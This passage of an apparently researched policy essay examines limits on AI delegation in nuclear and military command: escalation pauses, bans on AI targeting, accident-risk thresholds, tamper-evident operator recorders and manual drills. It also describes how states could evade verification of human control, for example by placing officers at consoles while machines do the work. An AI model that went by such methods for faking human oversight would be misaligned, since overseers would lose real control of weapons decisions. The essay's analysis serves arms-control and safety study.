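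A pause would give people time to notice that two automated systems were escalating in response to each other, much as the five-second halt in 2010 gave traders time to return to the E-mini market. In the earlier example, thirty responses, each 20 per cent larger than the last, made the latest move about 237 times as large as the first. If both systems had to stop after five responses and wait for an officer, the latest move would be only about 2.5 times as large as the first.

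A state could cheat by using the pause to attack. The rules could reduce this danger by letting each side keep shooting down incoming missiles but barring its machines from raising alert levels, moving strike forces or entering the other side's networks. An aggressor might still gain a few minutes, so governments would be unlikely to accept long pauses when they expected an attack.

In this example, a pause by one side would work too. The rival's machine only responds to the last move, so it would stop if the other machine did. A state therefore wouldn't need to wait for an agreement before limiting how far its own systems may escalate. Such a limit would end an exchange that nobody wanted, though it wouldn't stop a rival that had decided to attack.

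### Keeping AI out of particular nuclear tasks

Existing pledges on nuclear weapons mostly require a human to be involved in the decision. Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want governments to also set clear limits on the amount and kind of AI they use in nuclear systems.

In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), the executive director of the Arms Control Association, proposes some possible limits. He would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch systems and ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, including new targets during a war. States would report regularly on the AI in their nuclear command systems to an international group of experts.

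McGuire opposes excluding AI entirely from nuclear command because he expects it to be hugely beneficial for detecting attacks. His position overlaps with Kimball's, whose proposal would let AI analyse a warning but not act on it. McGuire is also willing to consider a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which would cover weapons like Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia says it is developing.

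A government could evade a ban on AI targeting by running the software on a separate computer and having an officer copy out the results. Inspectors would find no AI in the command system. Physical disconnection is easier to show, because engineers can trace cables, but no nuclear power is likely to let a rival's engineers trace all of them. The reports Kimball wants would therefore depend mainly on each government's honesty, with leaks and espionage as a partial check.

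In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) see no simple way to verify promises of human control, and think such promises can give a false sense of safety. They suggest that states agree on a maximum risk of accidental nuclear launch, such as one in ten million a year. The idea comes from civil nuclear power, where in 1986 the US regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radiation per million years of reactor operation.

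To apply the method, engineers would trace how one error could lead to a launch. Suppose an AI system falsely reports one attack a year. Other sensors expose 999 in 1,000 such errors, watch officers catch 99 per cent of those that remain, and leaders reject 99 per cent of the rest. The chance of an accidental launch from this cause is then one in ten million a year. If automation bias leads the officers to catch only half of the errors that reach them, the chance rises to one in 200,000 a year.

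The calculation shows why having a person in the loop isn't enough, but its precision is misleading. Nobody has good data on how leaders respond to convincing false warnings, and the safeguards could fail together if they all relied on the same faulty data. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risk impossible to calculate with confidence. A rival couldn't check the figures either. The method seems more useful for finding weaknesses in a government's own system than for setting the terms of a treaty.

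### Proving that a person approved an attack

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes that armed forces keep secure records to show that their unmanned vehicles attacked under human control. Around 40 countries have armed drones, and around 30 make them.

A recorder in the operator's console could save what the operator saw during an attack, what command they gave and when. It would then compute a short code from the file and send the code to an international body. The code would reveal nothing about the attack, but it would change if anyone altered the file. If another country later complained, the state would hand over the file, and inspectors would compute the code again and compare it with the one sent earlier to check that the record is the original.

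The simplest way to cheat is to hire someone to approve everything. The timestamps would expose an operator who approved 50 attacks at two-second intervals, but not one who looked at each screen for a minute without thinking. A state could also keep some drones without recorders or switch the recorders off during a war. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann would therefore add routine inspections of bases and factories, with each country's intelligence services watching for large-scale cheating. They expect these measures together to deter states, because the military benefits of cheating are "uncertain and hypothetical".

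The drone war in Ukraine makes that last claim harder to accept, since guidance software there has already raised hit rates several times. But pilots still choose the targets before they lose the link to the drone, so a recorder could log their choice. The proposal would allow such drones while making it harder to field ones that choose targets by themselves, at least in large numbers.

The same records could cover systems like Maven, whose users already work on computers. They would show how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one. An army would have strong reasons not to give these records to a rival, but it could give them to its own parliament.

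### Making a rival's human control part of the bargain

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each side insist that its adversary keep people in command. The game shows why this could work even when each state is tempted to delegate. With a solo lead worth 5, a state gains 2 by delegating, while its rival loses 8. The rival could offer a concession worth 3, such as removing some of its missiles from the border, in return for the state not delegating, and both would be better off than if the state delegated.

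If two rival states agreed to limit delegation, each would want to check that the other was complying. A state could deceive inspectors by putting officers at consoles while machines did the real work. The inspectors could ask the officers to run an exercise by hand, with targets the inspectors had chosen. This would be harder to fake, but it would also show the rival how slowly the officers worked, which would be useful to an enemy. Neutral observers could reduce this problem by reporting only whether the officers had passed.

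### Why threats of sabotage fit this problem badly

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. This threat is easier to make against a sudden leap in AI development, because a huge data centre is visible and rivals have a reason to act before the work is finished. Slow delegation gives them no such target and no clear moment to act. A state is unlikely to risk war over a neighbour's decision to close a training course or change the default setting on a missile battery, because no single step gives the neighbour a decisive lead. Destroying the software would also not bring back the officers who used to do its job. An attack on military command systems could look like the start of a war, which would give the victim another reason to automate its response.

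### What one state can do alone

A government can avoid many of these difficulties by reducing its own need to delegate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) offers principles for states that are adding AI to their nuclear forces, starting with the principle that people remain the most essential part of nuclear command. A government can adopt these principles without its rivals' agreement.

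The most valuable step may be to give leaders more time. Kimball wants nuclear states to give up plans that call for prompt retaliation. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader who can wait that long will learn whether a warning was false. Vaddi also sees a role for AI, because faster detection would give a president more time to think. That helps only if the AI doesn't add false alarms.

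Leaders can wait only if their forces would survive a first strike. Horowitz predicts that states confident of this will take fewer risks with AI, while North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. In the game, suppose both states make their forces so hard to destroy that a state delegating alone gains 2 and the other loses 2, instead of 5 each. The accident risk of 3 then exceeds either amount, so neither state delegates, and neither needs to inspect or trust the other.

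AI could also make military forces easier to find. McGuire doubts that in five to ten years navies will be able to count on hiding submarines hundreds of feet long. Horowitz is more sceptical that AI will expose them, because underwater drones have limited power and trouble communicating, and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors. Vaddi can imagine states agreeing not to threaten each other's submarines, but he thinks the United States would refuse to give up the ability to do so, because it would want to attack enemy nuclear forces if a nuclear war began.

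The American plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons gives other states a reason to automate. The Pentagon may soon put less emphasis on that plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), which cites an NBC News report that the official leading a strategy review wants this change. The official wants more options for regional nuclear war, which could also alarm rivals.

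States can also practise working without their AI systems. A command with twelve batteries could have a different one work by hand each month. It would give up the advantages of automation on about 8 per cent of its batteries at any time, and every crew would get a month's practice each year. The drills should come without warning, since crews who know the date can prepare in ways they couldn't before a real failure. If crews did poorly, the minister would learn how much control the command had already lost.

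Drills require people who know the job, and finance ministries dislike paying for staff they rarely need. Officers who planned engagements before automation could serve as reservists, returning for two weeks a year to do the job and teach younger colleagues. A tax office could keep a small team that decides a random sample of cases without the software. The team would practise the old method and catch some of the system's errors, so it would be useful even in years when nothing failed.

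These measures cost least if a government starts them before the experienced people retire. A government under pressure might cut them first, because doing so saves money immediately and the harm may not appear for years. A legislature could make them harder to cut by requiring a minimum number of qualified staff and publishing the results of some drills.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree

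The sceptics doubt that states will accept many limits or keep them in a war. McGuire sees no clear limit on delegation beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, because more automation will bring more military power. Jordan Schneider, who hosted the discussion for ChinaTalk, finds it hard to imagine strong legal restrictions surviving the first week of a conflict. Even Vaddi, whose former colleagues negotiated the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, wouldn't call it an agreement. He counts it as a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. The two governments have not published matching language on the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

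Politics could also get in the way. In the interview where he announced the understanding, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. The US government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named those restrictions among the threats to the détente. Arms control also has a poor record more broadly, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

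A more hopeful argument is that some measures need little agreement. American and Chinese specialists have met unofficially since 2019 to discuss AI and national security, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Each team wrote its own glossary so that the other would know what it meant by each term. That would help the two governments too, since they can't agree on whether to call the technology "super intelligence". The official talks now include an incident channel and a planned memorandum between the armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said this emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make stability more durable, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

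Rivalry over chips need not prevent such measures, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement while building thousands of nuclear weapons. But their navies had already had enough frightening encounters at sea to want rules. American and Chinese autonomous systems have had fewer, so officers may see less need for an agreement until a serious accident happens.

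The sceptics are probably right that a government fearing defeat would abandon a limit on automatic weapons, and that its enemy couldn't check in time. But Schneider's doubt is about a war that has already begun. An incident notice or an agreed pause would be most useful before then, while both governments still wanted to avoid war, so it could be worth having even if neither side would honour it once fighting started.
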